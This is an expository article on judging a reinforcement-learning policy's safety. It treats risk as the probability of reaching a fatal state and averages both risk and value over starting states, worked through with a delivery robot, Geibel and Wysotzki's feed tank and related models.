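# Judging a policy's safety by its risk and expected value averaged over starting states

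## The model: states, policies, fatal states and starting states

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state that depends partly on chance. Researchers use the model in control engineering, operations research and reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward. A policy is a fixed rule for choosing an action in each state, and much of the theory is about finding the policy with the highest expected reward.

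In safety work, someone often already has a policy, such as a robot's controller, and wants to know how good it is before switching it on. Much of the answer lies in two numbers, the probability that the policy ever runs into a catastrophe and the total reward it earns on average. Both depend on the agent's starting state. Since the evaluator usually can't know that state in advance, they average each number over the possible starting states, weighted by probability. These averages are easy to calculate once the model is specified, so most of the possible mistakes are in the model itself.

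### States, actions and rewards

A *state* describes the agent's situation, and an *action* is one of the options it has there. For each state s and action a, the model contains *transition probabilities* P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′. It also contains a *reward* r, a number that can be negative to represent a penalty. If the reward is random, only its expectation matters for what follows.

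"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. This is better read as a requirement on how the state is defined than as a claim that the world has no memory. The state must include anything in the past that still affects the future.

A state can contain enough information to predict reward but not risk. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, study a tank that feeds a distillation column. The agent sets the outflow, and its reward depends only on how close the outflow is to a target. It fails if the tank level goes outside fixed limits. If the state records only the time step, the agent can still predict its reward from the outflow it chooses. But it cannot properly judge the risk of failure, which also depends on its earlier choices. For example, an overflow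 is more likely if the outlet has been shut for several steps. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore add past actions to the state.

### Policies and returns

A *deterministic* policy picks one action in each state. A *randomised* policy assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. Either kind is *stationary* if it does not change with time or depend on the history. Geibel and Wysotzki consider only stationary deterministic policies, partly because they want the agent's behaviour to be predictable.

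The rewards of one run add up to the *return*:

R = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 9 if it comes one step later and for about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later. With γ = 1, every reward counts in full and the sum may grow without limit, so undiscounted problems need some guarantee that the run ends. The usual guarantee is that the policy is *proper*, meaning that with probability one it reaches a state where the run stops.

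### How episodes end and begin

An *episode* is one run of the policy from start to finish, and a *terminal state* is a state that ends an episode. For mathematical convenience, the agent then stays in the terminal state forever and collects zero reward, so the infinite sum above covers episodes of any length.

A *fatal state* is a terminal state that counts as a catastrophe. Geibel and Wysotzki call these error states, and *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) calls them failure states. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), García and Fernández adopt Geibel and Wysotzki's 2005 definitions. They distinguish error states, which end the agent's control with damage or injury to the agent or to anything else, from other terminal states, which end it normally. No state belongs to both sets.

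Whoever builds the model decides which states are fatal. Geibel and Wysotzki motivate their work with a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure gets too high, but in the tank problem they solve, a fatal state is one where a level or concentration is outside its permitted range. They artificially stop the process when this happens and record an error, which they can do because only the first violation matters in that problem. Since "fatal" may mean a death or just a reading outside its limits, the probability of reaching a fatal state means little without the list of fatal states.

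The *starting distribution*, written μ, gives the probability that an episode begins in each state. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, includes it in the definition of the MDP. The 2020 paper on risk-constrained policies has a single initial state, which is the special case where μ gives that state probability 1. Geibel (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, allows any distribution and mentions the uniform one as an example.

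In the classical problem of maximising expected reward, some stationary deterministic policy is best from every state, so it is also best on average for any choice of μ. But μ can affect how an evaluator judges a given policy or chooses between two imperfect ones.

### Fixing the policy leaves a Markov chain

Once the policy is fixed, the agent has no decisions left to make. What remains is a *Markov chain*, a process that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. For a deterministic policy the construction is almost trivial: as *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (2025) puts it, one removes every action that the policy does not prescribe. For a randomised policy one averages over the actions, with the formula that *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives (in slightly different notation):

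P_π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

If one action leads to s′ with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.5, and the policy picks each half the time, the chain moves to s′ with probability 0.35. The expected reward of a step, r_π(s), is averaged over the actions in the same way.

This makes evaluating a policy much easier than finding a good one. Evaluation only requires computing expectations in a chain with fixed probabilities. A search for the best policy has to compare the actions in every state and take a maximum, and the best action in one state depends on what the agent will do in the others.

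The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return when the policy starts there:

V(s) = E[R | s₀ = s]

Nobody needs to add up infinitely many terms to find it. The return is the first reward plus γ times the return from the next state onward. Taking expectations on both sides gives the recursive equation for the value, known as the Bellman equation:

V(s) = r_π(s) + γ Σ_s′ P_π(s′ | s) V(s′)

Terminal states have value 0. There is one such equation for each remaining state, and all of them are linear, so a model with two non-terminal states needs only two equations in two unknowns. (The probability of ending in a fatal state obeys an equation of the same form.)

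### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels through a building whose floor is dry in some places and wet in others. The model has two non-terminal states, dry and wet, and two terminal states, delivery and a fall, of which only the fall is fatal. Every step, including the last, subtracts 0.6 from the total reward. A delivery adds 10, a fall adds nothing, and rewards are not discounted.

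The operator must choose between two finished controllers, policy 1 and policy 2, and cannot combine the dry-floor half of one with the wet-floor half of the other. Each row of the table gives the probabilities for one step.

| Policy | Robot is on | Delivery | Dry floor next | Wet floor next | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry floor | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | wet floor | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 |
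| 2 | dry floor | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | wet floor | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.08 |

The table already contains the two Markov chains, so the actions behind it no longer matter.

Both policies are proper, meaning that their episodes end with probability 1, which matters because γ = 1. A robot that has neither delivered nor fallen must be going back and forth between dry and wet floor. Under policy 1 it completes a round trip with probability 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.1, so after ten steps it is still under way in 1 episode out of 100,000. Under policy 2 that probability is 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.2, and about 3 episodes in 10,000 are still under way after ten steps.

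Now for the values of policy 1. On dry floor the robot pays 0.6, has a 0.80 chance of earning 10, and otherwise continues from wet floor:

V(dry) = −0.6 + 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × V(wet) = 7.4 + 0.20 × V(wet)

On wet floor it pays 0.6, has a 0.32 chance of earning 10, and returns to dry floor with probability 0.50. The fall has probability 0.18 but value 0, so it drops out of the sum:

V(wet) = −0.6 + 0.32 × 10 + 0.50 × V(dry) + 0.18 × 0 = 2.6 + 0.50 × V(dry)

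Substituting the wet-floor equation into the dry-floor one gives

V(dry) = 7.4 + 0.20 × (2.6 + 0.50 × V(dry)) = 7.92 + 0.10 × V(dry)

so that 0.90 × V(dry) = 7.92 and V(dry) = 8.8. Then V(wet) = 2.6 + 0.50 × 8.8 = 7.0.

For policy 2, the equations are V(dry) = 4.4 + 0.50 × V(wet) and V(wet) = 4.6 + 0.40 × V(dry). Solving them with the same steps gives V(dry) = 8.375 and V(wet) = 7.95.

Policy 1 earns 0.425 more than policy 2 from dry floor, and policy 2 earns 0.95 more from wet floor. An operator who wants a single figure for each policy's value has to know how often the robot starts on each floor.

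### Why a second number, and where it came from

The term for a fall dropped out of the wet-floor equation because the value counts a fall only as an undelivered parcel. If the robot never fell under policy 1, but with the same probability of 0.18 rolled to a charger and ended its shift without delivering, every number in the calculation would stay the same, including the values 8.8 and 7.0. The value leaves out any harm the fall causes, such as the robot landing on somebody's foot.

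The obvious fix, a large penalty for falling, makes falling unattractive but doesn't show how likely it is. With a penalty of 50, the values of policy 1 become 6.8 from dry floor and −3.0 from wet floor. A reader who sees only the −3.0 cannot tell whether the robot falls often or merely delivers badly. Geibel and Wysotzki object to the penalty method because it leaves the probability of an error unknown, and a user may want to limit that probability. They also object on moral grounds. In the chemical plant, the return stands for the plant's yield, and they find it inappropriate to include a penalty for an explosion in the same number when human lives are at stake.

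The alternative is to keep the probability as a separate number, an idea that dates to planning research of the 1990s. Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, dropped the requirement that a plan provably reach its goal. Their planning problem consists of a probability distribution over initial states, a goal, actions with uncertain effects, and a threshold for the probability of success. Goldman and Boddy (1994), in *Epsilon-Safe Planning*, similarly looked for plans that succeed with probability at least 1 − ε, where the user supplies ε.

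Fulkerson, Littman and Keim (1997) defined the safety of a plan as the probability that it reaches a goal state, and looked for the lowest-cost plan that was safe enough, according to Geibel and Wysotzki. If every episode ends either at a goal or in a fatal state, safety is 1 minus the risk. This no longer holds if an episode can end in some other way. When the robot stops at its charger, it has reached no goal and harmed nobody, which lowers the plan's safety without changing its risk.

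In *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, Geibel (2001) considered MDPs with fatal states and defined risk as the probability of entering one. At the time, "risk" in this literature mostly meant the variance of the return. Geibel discounted the value but not the risk, so entering a fatal state late counts as much toward the risk as entering one early. The aim is to find the policy with the highest value among those whose risk stays below a bound chosen by the user.

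The 2005 paper with Wysotzki developed this further. It averages value over the starting states but requires the risk to stay below the bound from each starting state separately. Geibel's 2006 paper averages the constrained quantity in the same way as the value. This is a weaker requirement, because a bound on risk that holds from every starting state also holds on average, for any starting distribution, while a bound that holds on average can be exceeded from some starting states.

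## Risk as the probability of reaching a fatal state

The risk of a state, written ρ(s), is the probability that an episode starting there ever reaches a fatal state. In symbols, Geibel and Wysotzki define it as

ρ(s) = P(s_t is fatal for some t ≥ 0 | s₀ = s)

The risk of a non-terminal state depends on the policy and has to be calculated. A fatal state has risk 1, because the catastrophe has already happened at t = 0. Any other terminal state has risk 0, because the episode has ended without a catastrophe.

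### A probability written as a sum of costs

Geibel and Wysotzki prove that risk, which is a probability, can also be written as an expected sum, just as a value is an expected sum of rewards. The methods for calculating or learning values therefore also work for risks.

The proof adds one more state, η, to the model. An agent that reaches a terminal state moves to η in the next step and stays there forever. Each transition also has a cost, separate from its reward, which is 1 when the agent moves from a fatal state to η and 0 otherwise.

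Now add up the costs of one episode. If the agent reaches a fatal state, it leaves that state exactly once and can't come back, so the total is 1. If it never reaches a fatal state, the total is 0. The expectation of a quantity that is either 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1, so

ρ(s) = E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … | s₀ = s]

where c_t is the cost at step t. There is no discount factor in this sum.

The agent receives the penalty of 1 when it leaves the fatal state rather than when it enters, because an episode that begins in a fatal state contains an exit but no entry. The formula therefore gives such an episode the correct risk of 1. The extra state also ensures that the agent receives the penalty only once. If it stayed in the fatal state and received the penalty at every step, the sum would grow forever.

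This argument applies to any set of target states, fatal or not. Mathematicians call the probability that a Markov chain ever reaches a given set of states a *hitting probability*. Sangalli, Reubsaet and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Lower and Upper Hitting Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, define it as the expected value of an indicator that is 1 if the path reaches the set and 0 otherwise. Risk is therefore the hitting probability of the fatal states in the Markov chain that results from fixing the policy.

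### The equation for risk

The recursive equation for risk comes from the same reasoning as the one for value. The agent takes one step, and from then on its risk is the risk of the state it has landed in. For every non-terminal state,

ρ(s) = Σ_s′ P_π(s′ | s) ρ(s′)

with ρ = 1 in fatal states and ρ = 0 in the other terminal states. Rewards do not appear anywhere.

For the delivery robot under policy 1, the two equations are

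ρ(dry) = 0.80 × 0 + 0.20 × ρ(wet) = 0.20 × ρ(wet)

ρ(wet) = 0.32 × 0 + 0.50 × ρ(dry) + 0.18 × 1 = 0.18 + 0.50 × ρ(dry)

Substituting the first into the second gives ρ(wet) = 0.18 + 0.10 × ρ(wet), so 0.90 × ρ(wet) = 0.18 and ρ(wet) = 0.20. Then ρ(dry) = 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04.

For policy 2, the equations are ρ(dry) = 0.50 × ρ(wet) and ρ(wet) = 0.08 + 0.40 × ρ(dry). Solving them the same way gives ρ(dry) = 0.05 and ρ(wet) = 0.10.

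| Policy | Risk from dry floor | Risk from wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The robot cannot fall on dry floor under either policy, but starting there still carries risk because it may move onto wet floor before it delivers. Policy 2 moves it onto wet floor more often (with probability 0.50 per step, against 0.20 under policy 1), but the risk from wet floor is half as high as under policy 1. For a robot starting on dry floor, these two effects nearly cancel, and policy 1 is slightly safer.

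### Why the smallest solution is the right one

The robot's equations have exactly one solution because every episode ends. The solution may not be unique if the agent can go on forever without reaching a terminal state.

Suppose that the robot under policy 1 has a new problem on wet floor. With probability 0.32, instead of delivering, it now gets stuck against a door frame and spins its wheels forever. Being stuck is harmless and the chance of a fall on each step is the same as before, so the risk from wet floor should still be 0.20. But the equation for the new state is

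ρ(stuck) = 1 × ρ(stuck)

which is true of any number. If someone puts in 0, the other equations give 0.20 from wet floor and 0.04 from dry floor, as before. If they put in 1, the equations give about 0.56 and 0.11, and every equation still holds. The algebra alone can't rule out the second answer.

The true risk is the smallest non-negative solution of the equation. Let ρ_k(s) be the probability of reaching a fatal state from s within k steps, so ρ₀ is 1 in fatal states and 0 everywhere else. Putting ρ_k into the right-hand side of the equation gives ρ_{k+1}, since the agent takes one step and then has k left. Any non-negative solution x is at least as large as ρ₀ in every state. The right-hand side preserves this order because it only multiplies by probabilities and adds. Applying it leaves x unchanged and turns ρ₀ into ρ₁, so x is also at least as large as ρ₁, and by repetition ρ₂ and so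 on. Since ρ_k rises towards the true risk as k grows, x is at least as large as the true risk. The true risk is itself a solution, so it is the smallest non-negative one.

One can first find all the states that have no path to a fatal state and set their risk to 0. The remaining equations then have a single solution, as Sangalli and colleagues show for finite chains.

The equations can also have more than one solution for reasons other than loops. *Section 8 Hitting times*, a set of lecture notes on Markov chains, gives the example of a random walk on the whole numbers that goes up with probability p and down with probability 1 − p. If p is 2/3, a walk starting at 1 has probability 1/2 of ever reaching 0, because it drifts upwards and may never return. Setting the probability to 1 from every starting state also satisfies the equations, but the smaller solution is again the correct one.

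The same argument gives a way to check a claimed bound without solving the equation. *On reachability of Markov decision processes* (Li, Guo and Guo, 2023) states as a lemma that if each state has a non-negative number at least as large as the right-hand side of its equation, computed from these numbers, then each number is at least the true risk from its state. Suppose someone claims that policy 1 has a risk of at most 0.05 from dry floor and 0.21 from wet floor. The right-hand sides are 0.20 × 0.21 = 0.042 and 0.18 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.205. Both are below the claimed numbers, so the claim is true.

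### Variance, worst cases and penalties

"Risk" has other meanings in reinforcement learning, and most of them concern the return. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) begin by objecting that the expected return ignores how much the return varies. They mention two standard remedies from control theory: optimising the worst case, and transforming the return with an exponential function so that bad outcomes weigh more. They consider the first typically too restrictive and the second hard to turn into a model-free learning algorithm.

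Variance is a poor guide to catastrophe because a policy can fail the same way in every episode. A controller that always makes the robot fall at its first step has a return of −0.6 every time, so its variance is zero even though its risk is 1. Geibel and Wysotzki found something similar in a small grid world with error states along two edges, where a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goals as fast as possible.

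Worst-case criteria have a different problem, because they can't distinguish between policies that share the same worst outcome. *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Heger, 1994) presents an algorithm that finds policies with the smallest worst-case total discounted cost. This makes sense if some policies can exclude the bad outcome. But under both of its policies, the robot can go back and forth between dry and wet floor for any number of steps, adding 0.6 to the total cost each time, and then fall. The worst case is equally bad for both, although one has twice the risk of the other from wet floor. All policies in the grid world also share the same worst outcome.

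The third alternative is a large penalty for failure, which combines the probability of failure and the value in one number. With a penalty of 50 for a fall, the value of policy 1 dropped from 8.8 to 6.8 on dry floor and from 7.0 to −3.0 on wet floor. Dividing these drops of 2 and 10 by 50 gives the risks, 0.04 and 0.20. Since this calculation also requires the unpenalised value, one might as well report the risk and the value separately from the start.

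### The feed tank

Geibel and Wysotzki tried their definition on the feed tank, where the agent controls the outflow to a distillation column. The tank starts at level 0.4 and must stay between 0.25 and 0.75 throughout an episode of 16 steps. At each step the agent picks one of 21 outflow rates between 0.55 and 1.05, and the level rises or falls by a tenth of the difference between inflow and outflow. The inflow is random, but on average it starts at 1.8, falls to 0.2 in the second half and recovers to 1.2 at the end. The column works best at an outflow rate of 0.8, so the return is minus the sum of the squared deviations from 0.8.

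If the agent always chooses 0.8, its return is 0, the best possible. With average inflow, the tank level reaches 0.74 after four steps, just under the upper limit. Given the variances and correlations that Geibel and Wysotzki specify for the inflow, the probability that the level is over the limit then is about 30%. Later, when the inflow is low, the level can also fall too far, and after 14 steps the probability that it is under the lower limit is about 13%. Hardly any episode has both problems, so with a constant outflow of 0.8 the tank leaves its permitted range in more than 40% of episodes. A user who wants less risk has to accept some deviation from 0.8.

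The problem came from Li, Wendt, Arellano-Garcia and Wozny (2002), who had solved it analytically for linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows, obtaining a fixed schedule of outflows. Geibel and Wysotzki trained two kinds of controller, one that also follows a fixed schedule and one that reacts to the current tank level. They did 10 learning runs for each, and estimated the risk and value of every learned policy from 1,000 test runs. The table gives the sum of squared deviations (smaller is better) at two limits on the probability of leaving the permitted range. The figures for the learned controllers are averages over the learning runs.

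| Controller | Risk at most 0.2 | Risk at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Wendt and colleagues (2002), fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, reacts to tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The reacting controller did best, but it also had information that no fixed schedule uses. Of the two fixed schedules, the learned one did better at the looser limit and worse at the stricter one, so I don't think the table shows that learning beats analysis. The more useful result is that an agent can learn a failure probability from simulated episodes the same way it learns a value. Halving the permitted risk multiplied the deviation by about 2.6 for the reacting controller and by about 6 for the learned schedule.

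Geibel and Wysotzki then ran a 1999 algorithm by Neuneier and Mihatsch on the same tank. It has a parameter κ between −1 and 1 that is supposed to make the agent seek or avoid risk, in the sense of variable returns. Changing κ made no difference, as the algorithm kept finding the policy that always chooses 0.8. That policy earns the best possible return, 0, in every episode, so its returns don't vary. Aversion to variable returns therefore gives the agent no reason to abandon it, even though the tank often leaves its permitted range.

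A harder version of the task also limits the concentrations of two substances in the tank. The lowest risk Geibel and Wysotzki reached there was 0.062, so a user who required a risk of at most 0.05 would have got no policy. They suspect that including more information in the state, such as the inflow rates, would lower the risk.

### How long the policy runs

The tank's episodes stop after 16 steps, but the definition of risk has no time limit. To measure risk over a limited period, one can use ρ_k, the probability of reaching a fatal state within k steps. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls this a *bounded* reachability property, and the version without a time limit *unbounded*.

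Under policy 1, a robot on wet floor falls at its first step with probability 0.18. The second step adds no risk, because if the episode is still going, the robot is on dry floor. The robot is back on wet floor for the third step with probability 0.1, which adds 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018 and brings the total to 0.198. Later steps add another 0.002, for a total risk of 0.2. From dry floor, the risk within one step is zero under both policies, so an evaluator who looked only one step ahead would call the dry floor safe.

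The deadline hardly matters for the robot after a few steps, because its episodes are short, but it matters a great deal for a system that keeps running. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a self-driving car that moves between eight states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is driving faster than 15 metres per second, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. Popov and colleagues estimated the rates of moving between states from recordings of human drivers. In the four braking states, the car may overlook the hazard or respond to it wrongly, and an accident ends the run.

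Popov and colleagues then calculated the probability of an accident over missions of up to 9,100 hours, a little more than a year of non-stop driving. In one experiment, the car always detects hazards in time, but its driving policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ whenever it has to brake. The probability of an accident exceeds 3% after 9,100 hours. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, it stays well below 1%. Popov and colleagues had no data on how often the driving policy fails, so they tried a range of values. The 3% therefore depends on an assumed rate and doesn't describe any real car, but it shows how a failure rate that looks negligible adds up over a long mission.

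The arithmetic behind this is simple. If the probability of an accident in any one hour is a constant p, the risk over n hours is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A risk of 3% over 9,100 hours corresponds to a p of about 3.3 in a million. At that rate the risk is about 28% after 100,000 hours, and it goes on rising towards 1. In a model where an accident is the only way for the driving to end, the unbounded risk is 1 for every policy that has any failure rate at all. It can't distinguish a good driver from a terrible one. For a task like this, a risk figure needs a number of hours attached. (The same sum applies to a robot that starts a new episode every few minutes.)

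Discounting is another way to deal with long runs. Geibel and Wysotzki define a discounted risk by giving the cost at step t the weight γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, the equations for policy 1 become

ρ_γ(dry) = 0.9 × 0.20 × ρ_γ(wet)

ρ_γ(wet) = 0.9 × (0.18 + 0.50 × ρ_γ(dry))

and the solution for wet floor is 0.176, down from 0.20. A discounted risk can never exceed the actual risk, because every cost has a weight of at most 1. This is the wrong direction for an error in a safety figure. If the operator had set a limit of 0.18, policy 1 would appear to meet it from wet floor and would in fact break it.

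If there is a probability of 1 − γ, here 0.1, before every step that somebody calls the robot off for unrelated reasons, then the discounted risk of 0.176 is the probability that it falls before it finishes or is called off. If this describes the actual situation, the discounted risk is the correct one. Otherwise, γ gives later catastrophes less weight, which is easy to overlook. With γ = 0.99, a catastrophe 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one, and one 500 steps away counts less than 1% as much.

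Geibel and Wysotzki discount risk because their learning algorithm combines value and risk into a single weighted number, and it may oscillate if only one of the two is discounted. As a compromise, they suggest learning with the discounted risk but using the actual risk to check whether a policy meets the user's limit. This has little downside, since it only requires keeping two risk estimates per state.

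### Which states to count as fatal

The discussion so far takes the list of fatal states as given, but real harms often don't fit the definition. It sorts all outcomes into fatal and not fatal, allows at most one catastrophe per episode, and assumes that the catastrophe happens before the episode ends.

Assigning a cost of 1 to every fatal state ignores severity. A robot that topples over in an empty corridor and one that topples onto a child are both in the state "fall". One could replace the 1 with a number for how bad the outcome is, but the expected sum of costs would then be the expected harm, which is useful to know but isn't a probability. An expected harm of 0.04 could mean a 4% chance of a harm of size 1 or a 0.4% chance of a harm of size 10.

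Popov and colleagues instead calculate separate probabilities for serious and minor accidents. A serious accident can happen only when the car is driving fast, and a minor one only when it is driving slowly. In the experiment where the car overlooks one hazard in a thousand in every braking state, the probabilities after 9,100 hours are 0.001 for a serious accident and 0.0012 for a minor one. I think separating them is the better solution when there are only a few grades of harm. However, a minor accident also ends the run, so the figure for serious accidents leaves out any that would have happened later. The difference is tiny at probabilities this low, but it would be large in a model where minor accidents were common.

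A harm that doesn't end the episode can happen more than once. If the robot bumps into people and drives on, and each bump adds 1 to the total, the expected total is the expected number of bumps, not the probability of a bump. Suppose one episode in a hundred contains ten bumps and the rest contain none. The expected number is 0.1, but the probability of any bump is 0.01. Ending the episode at the first bump, as Geibel and Wysotzki do with the tank, recovers the probability but ignores everything that happens afterwards.

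One can also keep the sum as a cautious substitute for the probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on humanoid and aerial robots, does this to keep the probability of ever being in an unsafe state below δ over time steps 0 to T. It assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to an unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to a safe one. Without discounting, the total cost of a run is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. A policy passes the test if its expected total cost is at most 0. Its expected number of unsafe steps is then at most δ, and the probability of at least one can't be larger than that. A policy whose risk is below δ can still fail the test. In the example of the ten bumps, a policy with a risk of 0.01 would fail with δ = 0.05. With a discount factor γ below 1, a policy can also pass the test while its risk exceeds δ, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1 −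 γ.

The model can also miss harm that happens after an episode ends. A robot that delivers its parcel but leaves a trail of water may cause somebody else to fall an hour later, when the model has already recorded a success. The modeler can make episodes longer, or split "delivery" into separate states for wet and dry floors and count the wet one as fatal. But most puddles hurt nobody, so counting every wet delivery as fatal would overstate the risk of injury.

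*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, defines terms that are useful for deciding how early in a chain of events to count a state as fatal. A transition is *fatal* if its reward is below some threshold. A state is *supercritical* if no policy starting from it can guarantee that a fatal transition never occurs. A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical but at least one action from it is fatal or leads to a supercritical state.

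Hans and colleagues point out that many states look safe by their current reward but inevitably lead to a fatal transition. Their test case is a simplified gas turbine. More fuel means more power, but too much makes a humming in the combustion chamber build up and eventually damage the turbine. At each step the controller can change the fuel level by 0.05, and the humming is multiplied by twice the new level, so it grows whenever the level is above 0.5.

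Under the turbine's equations, a state can earn a high reward even when failure is already unavoidable. At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 1, the reward is about 3.2, nearly three times the 1.166 per step that the best policy averages. Even if the controller reacts at once and cuts the fuel at every step, the humming grows to 1.7, 2.7, 4.1, 5.7, 7.4 and then 8.9, which exceeds the sixth step's limit of about 7.9. Cutting the fuel more slowly only makes the humming grow more.

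Counting supercritical states as fatal does not change the unbounded risk, since the equation already gives them a risk of 1. It does make a difference when the evaluation has a deadline. In the example, an evaluation that stops after five steps would record no damage, even though damage is certain at the sixth, unless supercritical states count as fatal.

In the turbine model nothing is random, so "no policy can guarantee safety" means that disaster is certain. In a random model, it means only that every policy has some risk, however small. If the robot's two controllers are the only ones available, wet floor is supercritical, because the robot can fall there under either one. Dry floor is supercritical too, because under either controller the robot may move from it onto wet floor. If the operator declared every supercritical state fatal, the robot would have a risk of 1 before it moved.

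Even counting only wet floor as fatal would distort the comparison. The risk from dry floor would become 0.20 under policy 1 and 0.50 under policy 2, and the risk from wet floor would be 1 under both. Policy 1 would then look at least as safe as policy 2 from every starting state, and the figures would no longer show that it falls twice as often as policy 2 when it starts on wet floor.

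## Calculating the averages from a known model

The delivery robot has a separate risk and value for each starting floor, but its operator has to choose a controller before anyone knows where the next episode will start. Suppose the robot's log shows that 80% of episodes start on dry floor and 20% on wet floor. The *average risk* of a policy is the sum of the risks of the starting states, each weighted by the probability of starting there. The *average value* is the same sum with values in place of risks:

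ρ(μ) = Σ_s μ(s) ρ(s)

V(μ) = Σ_s μ(s) V(s)

For policy 1 this gives

ρ(μ) = 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.072

V(μ) = 0.8 × 8.8 + 0.2 × 7.0 = 8.44

and for policy 2 the results are 0.060 and 8.29. Policy 1 earns slightly more, but it falls in about 72 episodes out of 1,000, against 60 for policy 2.

The average risk is itself a probability, the chance that an episode ends in a fall when the starting floor is also random. To see this, add a state called "start" to the model. From there the robot moves to dry floor with probability 0.8 and to wet floor with probability 0.2, and this step costs nothing. The risk equation for the new state is

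ρ(start) = 0.8 × ρ(dry) + 0.2 × ρ(wet)

which is the average risk, and the value works the same way. With this trick, a method that allows only one initial state, like the one in the 2020 paper on risk-constrained policies, can handle any starting distribution. The extra step needs some care, though. With a discount factor, the value of "start" is γ times the average value, so one has to divide by γ at the end. And to get the average risk within k steps, one has to give the enlarged model k + 1.

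### Counting visits instead

The calculation so far runs backward, from the outcomes to the states that lead to them. We can also follow the robot forward from its start and count how often it passes through each state.

Let d(s) be the expected number of visits to state s in one episode. The robot can be in s because it started there or because it has just moved there from another state t, so

d(s) = μ(s) + Σ_t d(t) P_π(s | t)

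where the sum runs over the non-terminal states. Mertens, Katoen and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Computing Expected Visiting Times and Stationary Distributions in Markov Chains*, state that this system has exactly one solution for the states that the agent eventually leaves for good. (In reinforcement learning, d usually goes by the name of occupancy measure.) For policy 1 the equations are

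d(dry) = 0.8 + 0.50 × d(wet)

d(wet) = 0.2 + 0.20 × d(dry)

and the solution is 1.0 visits to dry floor and 0.4 to wet floor. The 1.0 doesn't mean that every episode passes over dry floor. One episode in ten starts on wet floor and ends there, and other episodes make up for it by returning to dry floor.

Every step on wet floor has a 0.18 chance of a fall, so the expected number of falls per episode is 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.072. Since an episode contains at most one fall, this is also the probability of a fall, and it agrees with the backward calculation. For the value, multiply the visits by the expected reward of one step, which is 7.4 on dry floor and 2.6 on wet floor:

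V(μ) = 1.0 × 7.4 + 0.4 × 2.6 = 8.44

Under policy 2 the expected visits are 1.1 and 0.75. The average risk is 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.060 and the average value is 1.1 × 4.4 + 0.75 × 4.6 = 8.29. Policy 2 has the lower average risk because, although it spends nearly twice as many steps on wet floor, each of these steps is less than half as dangerous.

Mertens and colleagues also use the visits to describe the episodes that end in a particular way, which requires solving one more linear system of the same size. Under policy 1, episodes ending in a fall last 1.67 steps on average, and those ending in a delivery last 1.38. The robot starts on wet floor and falls on the first step with probability 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036, which accounts for half of all falls. A safeguard that needs one step to switch on would be too late to prevent these falls.

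### Which route is cheaper

Matrix notation makes it easier to compare the two routes. Let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities between non-terminal states, f the column of probabilities of reaching a fatal state in one step, and r the column of expected one-step rewards. For policy 1, with dry floor first, Q has the rows (0, 0.20) and (0.50, 0), f is (0, 0.18) and r is (7.4, 2.6). Then

ρ = f + Qρ, so ρ = (I − Q)⁻¹ f

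V = r + γQV, so V = (I − γQ)⁻¹ r

dᵀ = μᵀ + dᵀQ, so dᵀ = μᵀ (I − Q)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and ᵀ turns a column into a row. The average risk is the product

ρ(μ) = μᵀ (I − Q)⁻¹ f

The backward route multiplies from the right and gets the risks on the way, while the forward route multiplies from the left and gets the visits. (For a discounted value, the forward route needs discounted visits, with γQ in place of Q. If μ includes fatal states, their probability has to be added to the average risk.)

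The matrix (I − Q)⁻¹ is the *fundamental matrix* of the chain. Each entry is the expected number of visits to one state when the episode starts in a given state. For policy 1, its rows are about (1.11, 0.22) and (0.56, 1.11). Mertens and colleagues note that computing the whole matrix is infeasible for large models. Neither route requires the whole matrix, since each solves a linear system for only one column or one row.

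The backward route requires solving one system for each quantity, but the solution works for any starting distribution. An operator who wants to see how the average risk changes between a rainy week and a dry one should use this route, because each new μ requires only another weighted sum. With the forward route, there is one system to solve for each starting distribution, and the solution can be reused for any number of quantities.

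Mertens and colleagues give an example where the forward method clearly takes less computation. The Fast Dice Roller is a program that uses fair coin flips to pick a number from 1 to N, each with the same probability. To check this for N = 6, the standard backward method solves six systems of equations, one for each outcome. The forward method solves one, which shows that the expected number of visits to each of three states is 1/3. The last coin flip sends half of each state's visits to each of two outcomes, so every outcome has probability 1/6.

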